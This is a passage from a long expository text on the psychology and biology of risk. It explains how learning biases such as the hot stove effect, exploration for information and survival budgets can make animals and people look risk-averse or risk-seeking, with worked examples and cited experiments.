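*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* shows that the theory can also predict risk seeking if the uncertain option's payoffs are negatively skewed, meaning that the option usually pays a little more than its average and occasionally far less. A learner's first few draws from such an option will probably all be above its average.

The table shows the results of the same simple rule for three gambles, each with an average payoff of 0. The last column gives the share of learners whose average is 0 or higher after ten draws if they see every payoff, including those they did not take.

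| Risky option | Still choosing it after 1 draw | After 5 draws | After 10 draws | After 10 draws, all payoffs seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (90%) or −9 (10%) | 90% | 59% | 39% | 74% |
| +1 (50%) or −1 (50%) | 50% | 31% | 25% | 62% |
| +9 (10%) or −1 (90%) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65% |

With the negatively skewed gamble, most learners still choose the risky option after five draws, so an experimenter who stopped there would report that they seek risk. By the tenth draw, most have had the large loss and stopped choosing that option. With the positively skewed gamble, nine out of ten abandon the risky option immediately. The bumblebees that avoided flowers with nectar on only a tenth of visits also faced a positively skewed gamble. The hot stove effect would predict this avoidance, but so would a concave utility function.

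People who learn from their own payoffs also respond to skew. In *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions* (2003), Barron and Erev had people choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. In one problem, one button always paid 3 points, and the other paid 4 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. People chose the risky button 63% of the time. In another problem, the risky button paid 32 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and people chose it less than a third of the time, even though its average payoff was 3.2 points in both problems.

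The hot stove effect alone cannot explain the 63%, since a learner who gives up after a zero or two should avoid that button too. People also seem to rely on small samples of their past payoffs, and most small samples contain few zeros or none. This tendency works against the hot stove effect in the first problem and with it in the second. The results suggest that reliance on small samples was the stronger influence in the first problem.

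### Learners who only sample less

All the learners so far abandon an option completely, which is often unrealistic. An animal that prefers one kind of plant will still come across the other kind while searching, and a firm that prefers graduates of one university will still hire some from another. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even if a bad start only makes the learner take a smaller sample of that option.

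In Denrell's main example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive or only one more otherwise. It then takes the simple average of all the payoffs. Across learners, this final average has a mean of −0.141, and Denrell reports that 58.7% of learners end with a negative average (an exact calculation gives 58.5%).

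The learner appears risk averse because its first two payoffs keep more weight after a bad start than after a good one. A learner whose first two payoffs average +1 has a sum of 2, and after ten more draws its expected average is 2/12, or about 0.17. A learner whose first two payoffs average −1 has a sum of −2, and after one more draw its expected average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely and equally misleading, but a bad start affects the final average four times as much.

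The general result follows from the same point. Let u be the true mean, let x̄ be the average of the first k payoffs, and let n be the number of payoffs the learner draws afterwards. The first sample then has a weight of w = k/(k + n) in the final average, and the expected final average is

u + Cov(x̄, w)

For any distribution of payoffs, the covariance is negative whenever a low first average leads to a smaller second sample, because the weight w is then large when x̄ is low. A learner who investigates disappointing options more thoroughly than pleasing ones has the opposite bias and overestimates payoffs. Denrell proved a similar result for learners who give more weight to recent payoffs.

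In the normal example, the bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the payoffs. With a standard deviation of 5, the mean final average is −0.705. An option with a constant payoff has no bias, so when a risky and a safe option have the same true average, the learner underrates the risky one. The bias shrinks as the samples grow, but many animal experiments give the subject only a few dozen visits to each option.

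A learner who takes the plain average ignores how few times it has sampled an option, whereas a Bayesian learner trusts a small sample less. Denrell shows that this removes the bias on average. If the options' true means vary around 0 and the learner knows this, the average belief across learners is also 0, whatever rule decides the sample size. But most learners still end up with a negative belief. With a standard normal prior and the same sampling policy as before, the share is 53.4% when the variance of the payoffs is 1 and 57.7% when it is 5. The negative beliefs rest on fewer draws, so they are less extreme than the positive ones, and the two groups cancel out in the average. An experimenter who counts how many subjects prefer each option will therefore find a majority against the uncertain one, but averaging the subjects' valuations will show no bias.

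### Showing people what they missed

If the hot stove effect causes a preference for safety, showing subjects their forgone payoffs should weaken that preference. A learner who lost on the first draw and moved to the safe option would then see the risky one pay +1 about half the time. In the symmetric example, the share choosing the risky option after ten draws would rise from 25% to 62%. The 62% includes the quarter of all learners whose average would be exactly 0, because the rule sends them all to the risky option. If they divided equally, the share would be 50%. The extra payoffs would give a subject that simply dislikes variance no reason to change its choice.

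*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* derives this increase in risk taking from its model and describes it as consistent with recent experiments. Yechiam and Busemeyer (2006), in *The effect of foregone payoffs on underweighting small probability events*, studied the effect for rare outcomes, where the theory's prediction is especially clear. If the experimenter shows the payoffs of the option not chosen, someone who moved to the safe option after a rare large loss will usually see the abandoned option paying well, and should be strongly tempted to go back to it.

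Trusting a stranger is also a risky option, and Fetchenhauer and Dunning used it for a direct test in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each of them in a game for money. Some learned how a person had behaved only if they had trusted that person, while others learned it every time. Participants generally underestimated how trustworthy the others were, but those who always received feedback underestimated it less. Those who received feedback only after trusting remained as cynical as those who received none. The groups differed only in the feedback they received, so a fixed dislike of being cheated cannot explain the difference.

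Other evidence is less favourable. *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, by Biele, Erev and Ert, reports two experiments in which the risky option switched between states according to fixed probabilities. The typical participant did not learn to avoid it, which the paper describes as contradicting the hot stove effect. People were more likely to repeat a risky choice after a win than after a loss, as the theory predicts, but they also showed inertia, tending to continue with the risky option even after a loss. This makes sense in a changing environment, as does returning to an option that paid badly some time ago, because the option may have improved. The theory requires a learner's low estimate of an option to stay low while the learner avoids that option. The experiments are good evidence that people do not always learn in this way, but weaker evidence about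 options whose odds never change, as in most risk experiments.

The review *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* identifies two conditions, besides the kind of feedback, under which people may return to an option that turned out badly. They may return if they can take precautions, such as turning off the stove, or if they have a theory of what happened, such as a belief that lightning never strikes twice in the same place.

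Forced trials should have much the same effect as forgone payoffs. The juncos had to visit the variable station eight times on each of their three days, so a bird that did badly there on the first day still got new evidence on the second. The hot stove effect is therefore a weaker explanation for the juncos than for bees or sparrows that forage freely. The effect may explain why the sparrows in *The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches* often came to avoid the variable wells.

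### Unequal learning from good and bad surprises

A subject that learns more from bad surprises than from good ones can also come to underrate a risky option, even one it keeps choosing.

Many models of learning assume that a subject keeps a single number for each option, its estimated value V, and adjusts it after each payoff r. The subject multiplies the prediction error, r − V, by a fixed fraction called the learning rate and adds the result to V. The unequal version uses one learning rate, α⁺, for positive errors and another, α⁻, for negative errors.

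Suppose the option pays H or L with equal chance. After a payoff of H the estimate rises by α⁺(H − V), and after a payoff of L it falls by α⁻(V − L). The estimate stops drifting when the rise and the fall are equal:

α⁺(H − V) = α⁻(V − L)

Solving for V gives the value around which the estimate settles:

V = (α⁺H + α⁻L) / (α⁺ + α⁻)

If the rates are equal, this is the true average. Suppose the risky source holds six seeds or none, and the bird has a learning rate of 0.1 for good surprises and 0.2 for bad ones. Its estimate settles around (0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 0)/0.3 = 2 seeds, where a full dish raises the estimate by 0.4 and an empty one lowers it by 0.4. The estimate keeps moving, but its average stays at 2 however many times the bird visits. The safe source produces no more surprises once the bird has learned it, so the bird's estimate there settles at 3 whatever the two rates are, and the bird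 will prefer the safe source. If the two rates were swapped, it would value the risky source at 4 seeds and prefer that.

Unlike a bird subject to the hot stove effect, this bird does not benefit from more experience. Seeing forgone payoffs would not help either if it learned from them at the same unequal rates. If its learning rate for bad surprises were three times its rate for good surprises, its estimate would settle at 1.5 seeds. That is also the certainty equivalent for the bird with a square-root utility and the bird that was wrong about the odds. The curved utility and the unequal rates make different predictions for other gambles, for instance when the experimenter adds the same amount to every payoff, but they are harder to separate in real data.

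Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, treat unequal learning rates as one case of a more general theory. They apply a utility function to the prediction error, the difference between a payoff and what the subject expected, rather than to the payoff itself, as in ordinary utility theory. A function that is steeper for negative errors than for positive ones describes the bird above, and a curved one can reproduce the main patterns of prospect theory, including the tendency to overweight small probabilities. They tested the model on people who made a series of investment decisions in a brain scanner. It fitted the choices significantly better than the standard model with no sensitivity to risk, and its prediction errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards.

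In an earlier experiment by Niv and colleagues (2012), participants whose choices implied a higher learning rate for bad surprises than for good ones tended to avoid risk, and those with the opposite pattern tended to seek it. This correlation does not show that the difference in learning rates caused the risk preferences, because the researchers estimated both from the same people's learning. A person with a curved utility function who learned at equal rates from good and bad surprises might produce similar estimates.

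### Bees in a computer

Two evolutionary simulations suggest that animals can misjudge risky options as a by-product of learning well.

In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (2002), Niv, Joel and colleagues simulated bumblebees foraging for nectar among flowers of different colours. Each bee's genes set the rules by which its small neural network changed with experience, and the bees that collected the most nectar had the most offspring. The rules that evolved let the bees respond quickly when a colour's nectar yield changed. They also made the bees avoid variable flowers in favour of constant ones with the same average yield. This happened even when the bees had evolved in a world where no flower varied from visit to visit, so selection cannot have favoured risk aversion for its own sake. A bee that learns quickly gives great weight to its latest visits, so one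 or two empty flowers are enough to send it to the other colour, even though it has no curved utility for nectar.

Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, asked which learning rates would evolve if good and bad surprises could have different ones. Their simulated agents chose between a less variable (safe) option and a more variable (risky) one. The safe option had the higher average in 35 tasks, and the risky option had the higher average in another 35. After 5,000 generations, agents that had evolved where the safe option was better learned faster from bad surprises, with a rate between 0.63 and 0.93. Where the risky option was better, agents learned faster from good surprises in all but three tasks, and in most of these tasks the rate for bad surprises had fallen below 0.25.

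In the first generation, the agents' two learning rates were still equal on average, at about 0.5. These agents already found the better option when it was the safe one. When the risky option was better, they still chose the safe one up to 63% of the time, depending on the task. The hot stove effect would produce this difference. Homma and Takezawa also found that in some of the tasks with a better risky option, agents did better if they chose more randomly, because the more consistent ones got stuck on the safe option after a few good payoffs from it.

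In a second set of simulations, each agent faced four different tasks in its lifetime, with 500 choices in each. If the risky option was better in at least one of the four, agents evolved on average to learn faster from good surprises than from bad ones. This looks like a correction for the hot stove effect, because an agent that learns little from bad surprises keeps sampling the risky option long enough to find out whether it is good or poor.

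If real animals evolved in a similar way, unequal learning should usually lead them towards risk. The evidence on the direction is mixed. Homma and Takezawa mention a review of recent studies in which people and some animals gave more weight to good surprises, but also research showing that people learn faster from negative experiences and remember them for longer. Unequal learning can explain why one individual takes more risks than another, but it is a less convincing explanation for why a whole species would avoid them.

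### Is a learned avoidance of risk a preference?

Denrell and March offered the hot stove effect as an alternative explanation for why people and organisations seem to dislike risk or change, attributing this to experience rather than traits. Denrell (2008), in *Organizational Risk Taking*, made the same argument about the link between how well organisations perform and how much risk they take. A simple model in which organisations avoid activities that have gone badly can produce this link without performance changing their appetite for risk, as researchers have usually assumed it does.

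An economist could reply that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, wherever it comes from. Oyarzun and Sarin (2011), in *Learning and Risk Aversion*, give this view some mathematical support. They study learners who have no beliefs about the odds and no utility function, only a rule that changes the probability of each choice after each payoff. Suppose a visit to a food source makes a bird more likely to return there, by an amount proportional to the square root of the number of seeds it finds. If the bird currently picks each source half the time, a visit to the safe source might raise the probability of returning there by 8.7 percentage points. A visit to the risky source would raise the probability of returning to that source by either 12.2 points or nothing, which averages 6.1, so over time the bird drifts towards the safe source.

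Oyarzun and Sarin prove that under certain conditions, mainly that behaviour changes slowly, a learner using such a rule will with high probability come to choose as if it knew the odds and maximised the corresponding utility. In the long run, the drifting bird's choices are indistinguishable from those of a bird that knows the odds and has a square-root utility. If a payoff's effect is proportional to its size, the learner is not expected to drift towards either source, so not every learner acquires a bias against risk.

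This equivalence does not extend to the hot stove effect. A learner that stopped choosing the risky option after poor early results has a false belief about that one option. It will return if someone shows it the true odds, and it will try a new gamble as readily as it tried the first. A subject with a concave utility will do neither. Calling both risk-averse would therefore lead to a wrong prediction about one of them once the options or the information changed. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* applies the idea to people who start companies. A founder whose venture fails may take a salaried job and never find out how a second venture would have gone. Good news about other people's second ventures might bring her back if she has misjudged her chances, but would be less likely to if she dislikes the risk itself.

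With unequal learning, the bird that values the risky source at 2 seeds is also mistaken, but it will make the same kind of mistake about every gamble it learns by trial, and more experience will not correct it. In that respect its learning rates behave like a trait. Homma and Takezawa suggest that this could explain a puzzling finding about people. In 2017 Frey and colleagues compared 39 measures of risk taking, including laboratory tasks, questionnaires and reports of everyday habits. The measures were only weakly correlated with one another, yet the researchers used a statistical model to identify a general factor underlying them. If people have stable learning rates but learn separately about investing, sport and health, their behaviour could differ greatly between these areas and still have something in common. Homma and Takezawa call their model conceptual and have not tested it on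 such data.

The bird with unequal learning rates still differs from one with an ordinary taste for safety, because it acquires its caution from the payoffs it experiences, one surprise at a time. If an experimenter could tell it the odds, it might have no reason to prefer the safe source.

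## How can a search for information look like a taste for risk?

A bird with unequal learning rates takes whichever source looks better at the time and learns only as a by-product. But a subject may also choose the risky option to learn about it, and the experimenter will count those choices as risk seeking.

### What a try is worth

Suppose a subject knows that one option always pays 0.5. The other pays either 1 or nothing, and the subject considers every probability of winning from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it has only one choice left, the two options have the same expected payoff, because the average of those probabilities is 0.5.

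With two choices left, it should try the unknown option first. That choice is worth 0.5 on average, like the known one, but it also affects the second choice. After a win, the subject puts the chance of another win at two in three, so it stays. After a loss, it puts the chance at one in three, so it moves to the known option and gets 0.5. Wins and losses are equally likely in advance, so the plan is worth

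0.5 + ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 0.5 = 1.083

Taking the known option twice is worth 1. The extra 0.083 is the value of the information from the first try, which the subject gains only because it can switch to the known option after a loss. If it tried the unknown option second, it would learn just as much but have no choice left in which to use the information.

The number of choices still to come is called the horizon, and information is worth more when the horizon is longer. In this example, starting with the unknown option adds 0.167 if there are three choices and 0.82 if there are ten.

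This raises the certainty equivalent. With two choices left, the subject would try the unknown option first if the known one paid less than 5/9 (about 0.556), and would be indifferent at 5/9. An experimenter who had set the unknown option's chance of paying out at one half would expect a risk-neutral subject to be indifferent at 0.5, and would conclude that this subject likes risk. On its last choice, the same subject would be indifferent at 0.5.

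If the odds really are even, the information is useless, since both options average 0.5. But the subject can't know this before trying the unknown option.

The apparent taste for risk doesn't last. With ten choices and even odds, all such subjects take the unknown option first, but only 24.6% take it on the tenth choice because of the hot stove effect. Over all ten choices, they take it 42% of the time. The same risk-neutral learners will therefore appear strongly risk-seeking if the experimenter analyses only the first choice, mildly risk-averse over all ten, and strongly risk-averse on the tenth.

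### Seeking information or choosing at random

A subject may also take the less promising option because its choices vary randomly. Psychologists call this random exploration, and use the term directed exploration for choices made to gain information. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* describes random exploration as noise added to the value of each option, so that the worse option sometimes gets the higher value. Random choices also produce information, which can be useful, but the subject did not make them for that purpose.

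In most experiments with repeated choices, a search for information is hard to tell apart from a taste for risk. People return to the options they like, so they know least about the ones that have paid badly. Someone who avoids a little-known option may be avoiding low payoffs, and someone who takes it may have chosen it by mistake.

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, designed a task to separate them. Princeton students played 320 short games, each with two slot machines. One machine paid between 4 and 30 points more than the other on average. Payoffs from both had a standard deviation of 8 points, and students were told that this variability never changed. The first four plays of each game were forced, with either one play on one machine and three on the other, or two on each. The student then had either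 one free choice or six, and could see from the start of the game which it would be.

The forced plays decided how much the student knew about each machine, whatever the machines had paid. The researchers analysed only the first free choice, because after that the students' own preferences again determined what they learned. They fitted a formula for the probability of choosing machine A over machine B, which, leaving out a term for a preference for one side of the screen, is

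P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(D + αI)/σ))

Here D is A's average points per play so far minus B's. I is 1 if A is the less-known machine, −1 if B is, and 0 if the student has played both equally often. The information bonus, α, is the number of points the student will give up to play the less-known machine, and σ is the amount of noise.

Suppose the less-known machine is 8 points behind, and the noise is 4. Without a bonus, the student would choose that machine 12% of the time. Raising the noise to 16 would increase this to 38%, but more noise could never raise it above 50%. A bonus of 12 points, with the noise still at 4, would raise it to 73%. So in a risk experiment with equal averages, noise can make a strong preference look weak, but a majority for the risky option must have some other cause, such as a search for information.

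Wilson and colleagues found both kinds of exploration. With six choices to come, students took the less-known machine half the time when it had paid 8 points less on average, which implies a bonus of about 8 points. The bonus was larger at the longer horizon for 25 of the 30 students analysed, and the noise was larger for 28. A fixed taste for the unknown could explain a bonus, but not why it grew when students had more choices in which to use the information.

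The students didn't explore optimally. Their bonus was larger than in the best possible strategy, which involves no noise. The researchers suggest that noise may partly make up for a badly chosen bonus, since the right one is difficult to work out.

Later studies with the same task support the distinction. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random* reports that magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected only directed exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* links directed exploration to how steeply people discount future rewards. This link makes sense if directed exploration is an investment whose benefits come later.

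### Staying with what is familiar

If information is valuable, a subject should be most interested in the options it knows least about. People mostly are, but Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy (2026), in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, found a regular exception. They had 194 people explore four tables on a screen, each with two decks of cards in two colours. Participants had to learn which deck at each table held more cards of a given colour. On each trial they chose between two of the tables and turned over one card. They earned nothing while exploring, but 25 cents for each correct answer in a later test.

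They usually chose the table they were less sure about. But on about a fifth of trials, when they knew very little about the two tables combined, they preferred the one they knew better. Noise would have made them choose the two tables about equally often, which did tend to happen when they had not seen either table for a while.

Abir and colleagues think that people do this to limit mental effort, because comparing two poorly known options is hard. Their evidence is indirect, because they could not measure the time saved and relied instead on a related habit, returning to the table chosen last, which went with faster decisions. They also state that avoiding uncertainty did not impair learning, but their results are less clear. Participants who avoided it more scored better in the test, but they also otherwise sought uncertainty more strongly. Once the analysis allowed for that, those who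 avoided uncertainty more scored worse.

So in a risk experiment, a subject may look cautious early on without disliking anything about the payoffs. If it is new to both options and happens to have tried the safe one more often, it may keep choosing the safe one because that option is easier to think about.

Children seem more willing than adults to accept losses to gain information. Liquin and Gopnik (2021), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, used blocks with either spots or stripes, in black or white. Some of the blocks, called zaffs, activated a machine and earned a reward, while the others brought a loss. In one version, every block was a zaff unless it had white stripes. Someone who lost on a white-striped block might decide that all stripes were bad and never discover that black-striped blocks earned a reward. Adults tended to make this mistake. Children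 aged 4 to 7 tried more blocks and learned the real rule better.

Children and adults both expected a block to be costly if it resembled one that had already cost them something, but the children were more likely to try it anyway. The difference therefore did not seem to come from what the children believed. When Liquin and Gopnik gave each group the kind of evidence the other usually collected, each group learned like the other.

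An experimenter who saw only the choices would conclude that the children liked risk. But the children may have wanted to know what the blocks did, or cared less about what they could lose. Their later choices suggest some of both, since they used what they had learned to win more rewards, but less efficiently than adults.

### Searching under the threat of loss

Prospect theory uses the shape of people's utility function to explain why they take extra risks to avoid losses. People might also explore more when they stand to lose, which could produce some of the same choices. *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* reports a test of this using a version of the horizon task. The machines added points in one block of games and subtracted them in the other. The analysis covered 34 people.

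People were more likely to take the less-known machine when they had more free choices ahead, and this effect was about the same size for gains and losses. Their choices also became noisier with more choices ahead, but were no noisier for losses than for gains. But people took the less-known machine more often when they were losing points, even when they had only one free choice and so could not use what they learned. Losses therefore made the unknown more attractive in itself, without making people search more for information. This looks like the taste for risk that prospect theory describes.

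The paper argues that even this may come from beliefs. Suppose a person expects a machine to add or subtract about 30 points, and gives that expectation the weight of one imagined play. (The numbers are chosen here for illustration.) The person's estimate is (−30 − 60)/2 = −45 for a machine that has subtracted 60 points on its only play, and (−30 − 180)/4 = −52.5 for one that has subtracted an average of 60 over three plays. The less-known machine looks better by 7.5 points because the expectation of a smaller loss counts for more when there are fewer plays to average it with. When the machines add points, the same calculation gives 45 and 52.5, so the less-known machine looks worse.

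Both explanations predict more interest in the unknown for losses than for gains, but they disagree about how this interest changes with the size of the payoffs. In the account based on expectations, the less-known machine's advantage shrinks from 7.5 points to 2.5 if the machines in the example subtract 40 points instead of 60. Prospect theory predicts a larger advantage for small losses, where the utility function is more strongly curved. In the experiment, people chose the less-known machine more often when losses were around 60 points than when they were around 40, as the account based on expectations predicts. For gains, they chose it more often around 40 points than around 60, which also fits that account, though this difference alone was not statistically significant. The paper also cites other researchers who found no difference between gains and losses when people learn about uncertain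 options from experience.

Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016), in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more*, analysed how often 198 people switched between a safe and a risky option. Each person had faced 12 problems and made 100 choices in each, seeing only the payoff they received. Of these people, 63% switched more often when the payoffs were losses, and 35% switched more often when they were gains. The difference was largest in the early choices and reversed after about 60.

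People who had switched more under losses than under gains did not show a stronger aversion to losses. In problems that mixed gains with losses and had a safe gain, they took the risky option 49% of the time, compared with 44% for people who had switched more under gains. When the safe option was a loss, the figures were 27% and 28%. Neither difference was significant.

Lejarraga and Hertwig treat switching as exploration, but their best-fitting model gives some reason to doubt this. They compared several learning models with a simple rule called win-stay, lose-shift, in which a person tends to repeat a choice if it paid at least as much as the previous one and to switch if it paid less. The rule fitted far better than the learning models, including those that gave extra weight to losses, and it reproduced the early difference between losses and gains. A person who follows this rule may learn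 a lot by switching, but is reacting to the last payoff and needs no plan to use the information. In the horizon task, which can identify a search for information, people showed no extra search under losses.

According to Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Weighs Risks*, Reitich-Stolero and colleagues more recently recorded single neurons while people learned to obtain gains and avoid losses. The participants explored more when avoiding losses, and the researchers traced part of this to noisier activity in the amygdala, a region involved in responses to threat. In the horizon task, choices about losses were no noisier, so the experiments disagree on this point. Both results suggest that people can choose an uncertain option more often under losses without having a utility function that favours risk.

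### Starlings that give up food for news

In the examples so far, information can bring a net gain if it improves a later choice. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, offered starlings information that they could not use, and the birds gave up most of their food to get it.

A starling chose between two lit keys by pecking one. If it chose the informative option, the key changed to one of two colours. One colour was always followed by food after ten seconds, and the other never was. Food arrived on 20% of these trials. If the bird chose the uninformative option, the key also changed to one of two colours, but both meant a 50% chance of food after the same ten seconds. The bird had to wait out the ten seconds whatever colour it saw, and the next trial began 25 seconds later. Each day, the birds made up to 140 choices, mixed with 280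 trials in which only one option was available, so they had plenty of experience with both.

After ten daily sessions, the six birds in the analysis were choosing the informative option 99.9% of the time, and so lost 60% of the food they could have had. The researchers then reduced how often that option gave food. The birds' preference did not change when it gave food on 15% and then 10% of trials, although at 10% they lost 80% of the available food. At 5%, they chose it about 75% of the time on average and differed more from one another. They came to prefer the other option only when the informative one never gave food.

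Unlike some of the learners in earlier sections, the birds had not misjudged the odds. When the researchers let them choose directly between the colours, they preferred the colour that meant certain food to the two uncertain colours 89% and 83% of the time. They preferred the colour that meant certain absence of food to the uncertain ones only 4% and 6% of the time. They knew which signals were good, but still chose the option that usually led to the worst one.

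No utility function that rises with food would produce the starlings' preference for the informative option. The only outcomes are food and no food, so a subject that prefers food should take the option that makes it more likely. An experimenter who looked only at the payoffs might still think the starlings were giving up food for a less variable supply. If a reward counts as 1, the informative option has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the uninformative one.

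A second experiment ruled out a dislike of variance more directly. For one group of birds, the informative option gave food as often as before, but the colour that signalled whether food was coming appeared only after the ten-second wait, just before the outcome. These birds almost never chose that option, while a control group with the original timing chose it 98% of the time. The odds and the variance were the same for both groups, and the only difference was when the birds learned what was coming.

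#### Why would a bird do this?

Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the preference to how predators hunt. A predator that sees its prey escape gives up the chase and looks for something else, so in nature it never has to wait for food that it knows will not come. Natural selection would therefore not have favoured birds that valued an option less because it involved such waiting. In the laboratory the bird does have to wait, but it values the option as if it could leave.

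Let p be the chance of catching the prey, t the length of a chase and s the average time spent searching between chases. Leaving out the time needed to eat, a predator that always completes the chase catches p/(s + t) prey per unit of time. One that gives up as soon as it knows the prey will escape spends only pt on chases, on average, so it catches

p / (s + pt)

If the predator also ignores the search time, p cancels out and the rate is 1/t. For a 10-second chase, that is one catch every 10 seconds, compared with one every 20 seconds for the uninformative option with even odds. The informative option then looks better whatever its chance of success. This fits the birds' choices when food came on 20%, 15% and 10% of trials, but not their weaker preference at 5%.

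The explanation therefore works only if the birds ignore two kinds of time. The researchers argue that search time is common to both options, so an animal leaves it out when learning their relative value. But leaving it out weakens their claim that the preference would maximise food if the birds could use the information. With 25 seconds between trials, a bird able to abandon hopeless waits would get food every 135 seconds on average from the informative option, and every 70 seconds from the other. The informative option would be better only if the search time were less than about 3.3 seconds. The birds' way of valuing the options may suit a world in which they can give up a chase, but it would be the best policy only where the next opportunity came quickly.

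Psychologists have proposed a different cause, called contrast. A bird that expects food only one time in five is pleasantly surprised by a signal that food is certain, and hardly disappointed by a signal that none is coming. To test this, the researchers removed the good signal for a third group, so that on lucky trials the key went dark until the food arrived. The birds preferred the uninformative option at first, but after several sessions they chose the informative one 98% of the time. This counts against an explanation that needs a striking signal. It does not rule out contrast completely, because the dark key predicted food as reliably as a colour had, and a bird that had learned this could still be pleased to see it.

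The birds might also simply like to know early. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite evidence that people and other animals prefer to resolve uncertainty sooner, and that monkeys will give up some of a reward to get advance information about it. A starling with that preference would behave as these did, both in the original task and when the information came late. This is compatible with the foraging explanation, which concerns why such a preference might have evolved. On either account, the experimenter's frame leaves out something the birds valued, and we can learn very little from their choices about how they feel about variable amounts of food.

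### Looking for a pattern

Some subjects may be trying to predict the outcomes one by one. In a common experiment, people guess again and again which of two lights will come on. One light, say the red, comes on 70% of the time and the green 30%, in random order. The best strategy is to guess red every time, which is right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess red on about 70% of trials and green on about 30%, a habit called probability matching. If their guesses are unrelated to the actual order, they are right only

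0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the time. A liking for variable payoffs can't explain this. If a correct guess earns a point, guessing red and guessing green have the same variance, 0.21, and green simply pays less often.

Matching makes more sense if a person suspects that the order is not random. She might think that the lights repeat in a cycle of ten, with seven reds and three greens. Any cycle she tests will include three greens, so she will guess green on 30% of trials while she is searching. If there is no pattern, she will average 12 fewer correct guesses over 100 trials of searching than if she had always guessed red. If she finds one, she will gain 30 correct guesses in every 100 trials afterwards. A 100-trial search is therefore worthwhile if the chance of finding a pattern is above 40% when 100 trials remain afterwards, or above 4% when 1,000 remain.

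A bird in the seed experiment might choose the risky source because of a similar suspicion. If the bird could learn when that source held six seeds, it could visit it then and take three from the safe source at other times, averaging 4.5 seeds instead of 3. The safe source has no pattern to discover, so repeated visits to the risky one might be attempts to predict it, even after the bird has learned the averages.

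Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, tested whether people who match are more likely to find a pattern. Participants predicted a random sequence first and then one with a pattern. Those who had matched in the random sequence were more likely to find the pattern. Always predicting the more common outcome earns more when the sequence is random, but a person who does so is not testing ideas about when the rarer one will appear.

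The result shows that matching can accompany a successful search, but it doesn't show that people match because they are searching. A person who has no pattern in mind and guesses whichever light came on last will also guess red 70% of the time and be right 58% of the time.

In reply, Koehler and James (2009) reported in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* that people playing for money kept matching even when they could not identify or exploit a pattern. Once someone had described the strategy of always choosing the likelier outcome, many of the matchers rated it as better. Koehler and James concluded that matching is a mistaken intuition that people can correct by thinking about the alternatives. Their first result is hard to explain as a search for a pattern, unless people carry over a habit from situations where searching helps. The second suggests that many matchers wanted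 to be right as often as possible, as the experimenter assumed, but had not thought of the better strategy.

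## What if the subject is not maximising its average payoff?

A bird that knows exactly what both sources yield may still prefer one if it is maximising something other than the average number of seeds, such as its chance of surviving the night or the food it gets per minute. A person might care about how fast their savings grow. Two options with the same average payoff can differ greatly on these other measures.

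### Enough food to last the night

A small bird can't feed after dark, so in winter it must end the day with enough energy to last until morning. Suppose the bird in the seed experiment has ten choices left before dusk. If it takes the safe source every time, it will collect exactly 30 seeds. If it takes the risky source every time, it will also collect 30 on average, but the total could range from 0 to 60.

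If the bird needs 30 seeds to survive, the safe source is certain to provide them. The risky source provides them only if at least five of the ten visits succeed, which happens in 638 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences, or 62.3%. If the bird needs 36 seeds, the safe source cannot provide enough. The risky source provides enough if at least six visits succeed, which has a 37.7% chance. A bird trying to survive should therefore avoid risk in the first case and seek it in the second, although the options are the same.

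Stephens derived this result in general form in 1981, and biologists call it the energy budget rule. Suppose the bird's reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it needs more than R to survive. Its chance of survival is

1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Both options have the same μ, so the bird can change only σ. If μ is above R (a positive budget), the fraction is negative, and a smaller σ makes it more negative, which improves the bird's chances. If μ is below R (a negative budget), the fraction is positive, and a larger σ brings it closer to zero, which again improves them.

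Stephens assumed that the bird uses one option all day. Houston and Rosenström explain that a bird free to switch should apply the same test before each choice. In the example, a bird that needs 36 seeds should gamble until the seeds it has, plus three for every choice left, reach 36. It should then use the safe source for the rest of the day. Switching this way raises its chance of survival from 37.7% to 54.9%, and on average it gambles on 68% of its choices.

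A bird that gambles under the budget rule switches to the safe source only after a win, because an empty visit leaves it further behind and gives it no reason to stop gambling. The opposite pattern (win-stay, lose-shift) is common in rats, monkeys and people, and Houston and Rosenström point out that the budget rule can't explain it.

### Does the rule hold?

Caraco and colleagues published the first tests in 1980, and the results supported the rule. But to keep the birds on a fixed budget, they made the wait after each reward proportional to its size. Kacelnik and Bateson object that the variable option therefore varied in timing as well as amount. In the 1990 junco experiment, Caraco and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the temperature, and so how much energy the birds needed, rather than how much food they got. The juncos again shifted in the predicted direction.

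Most later experiments did not find the shift. Houston and Rosenström report that a 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden included 35 studies that manipulated the energy budget while varying the amount of food, and that only 10 found the predicted shift.

Some of the negative results may come from testing unsuitable animals. Many involved larger species, which can survive a day with too little food by using their reserves. The experimenters may also have worked out the wrong prediction, since a laboratory can differ from the environment in which an animal evolved.

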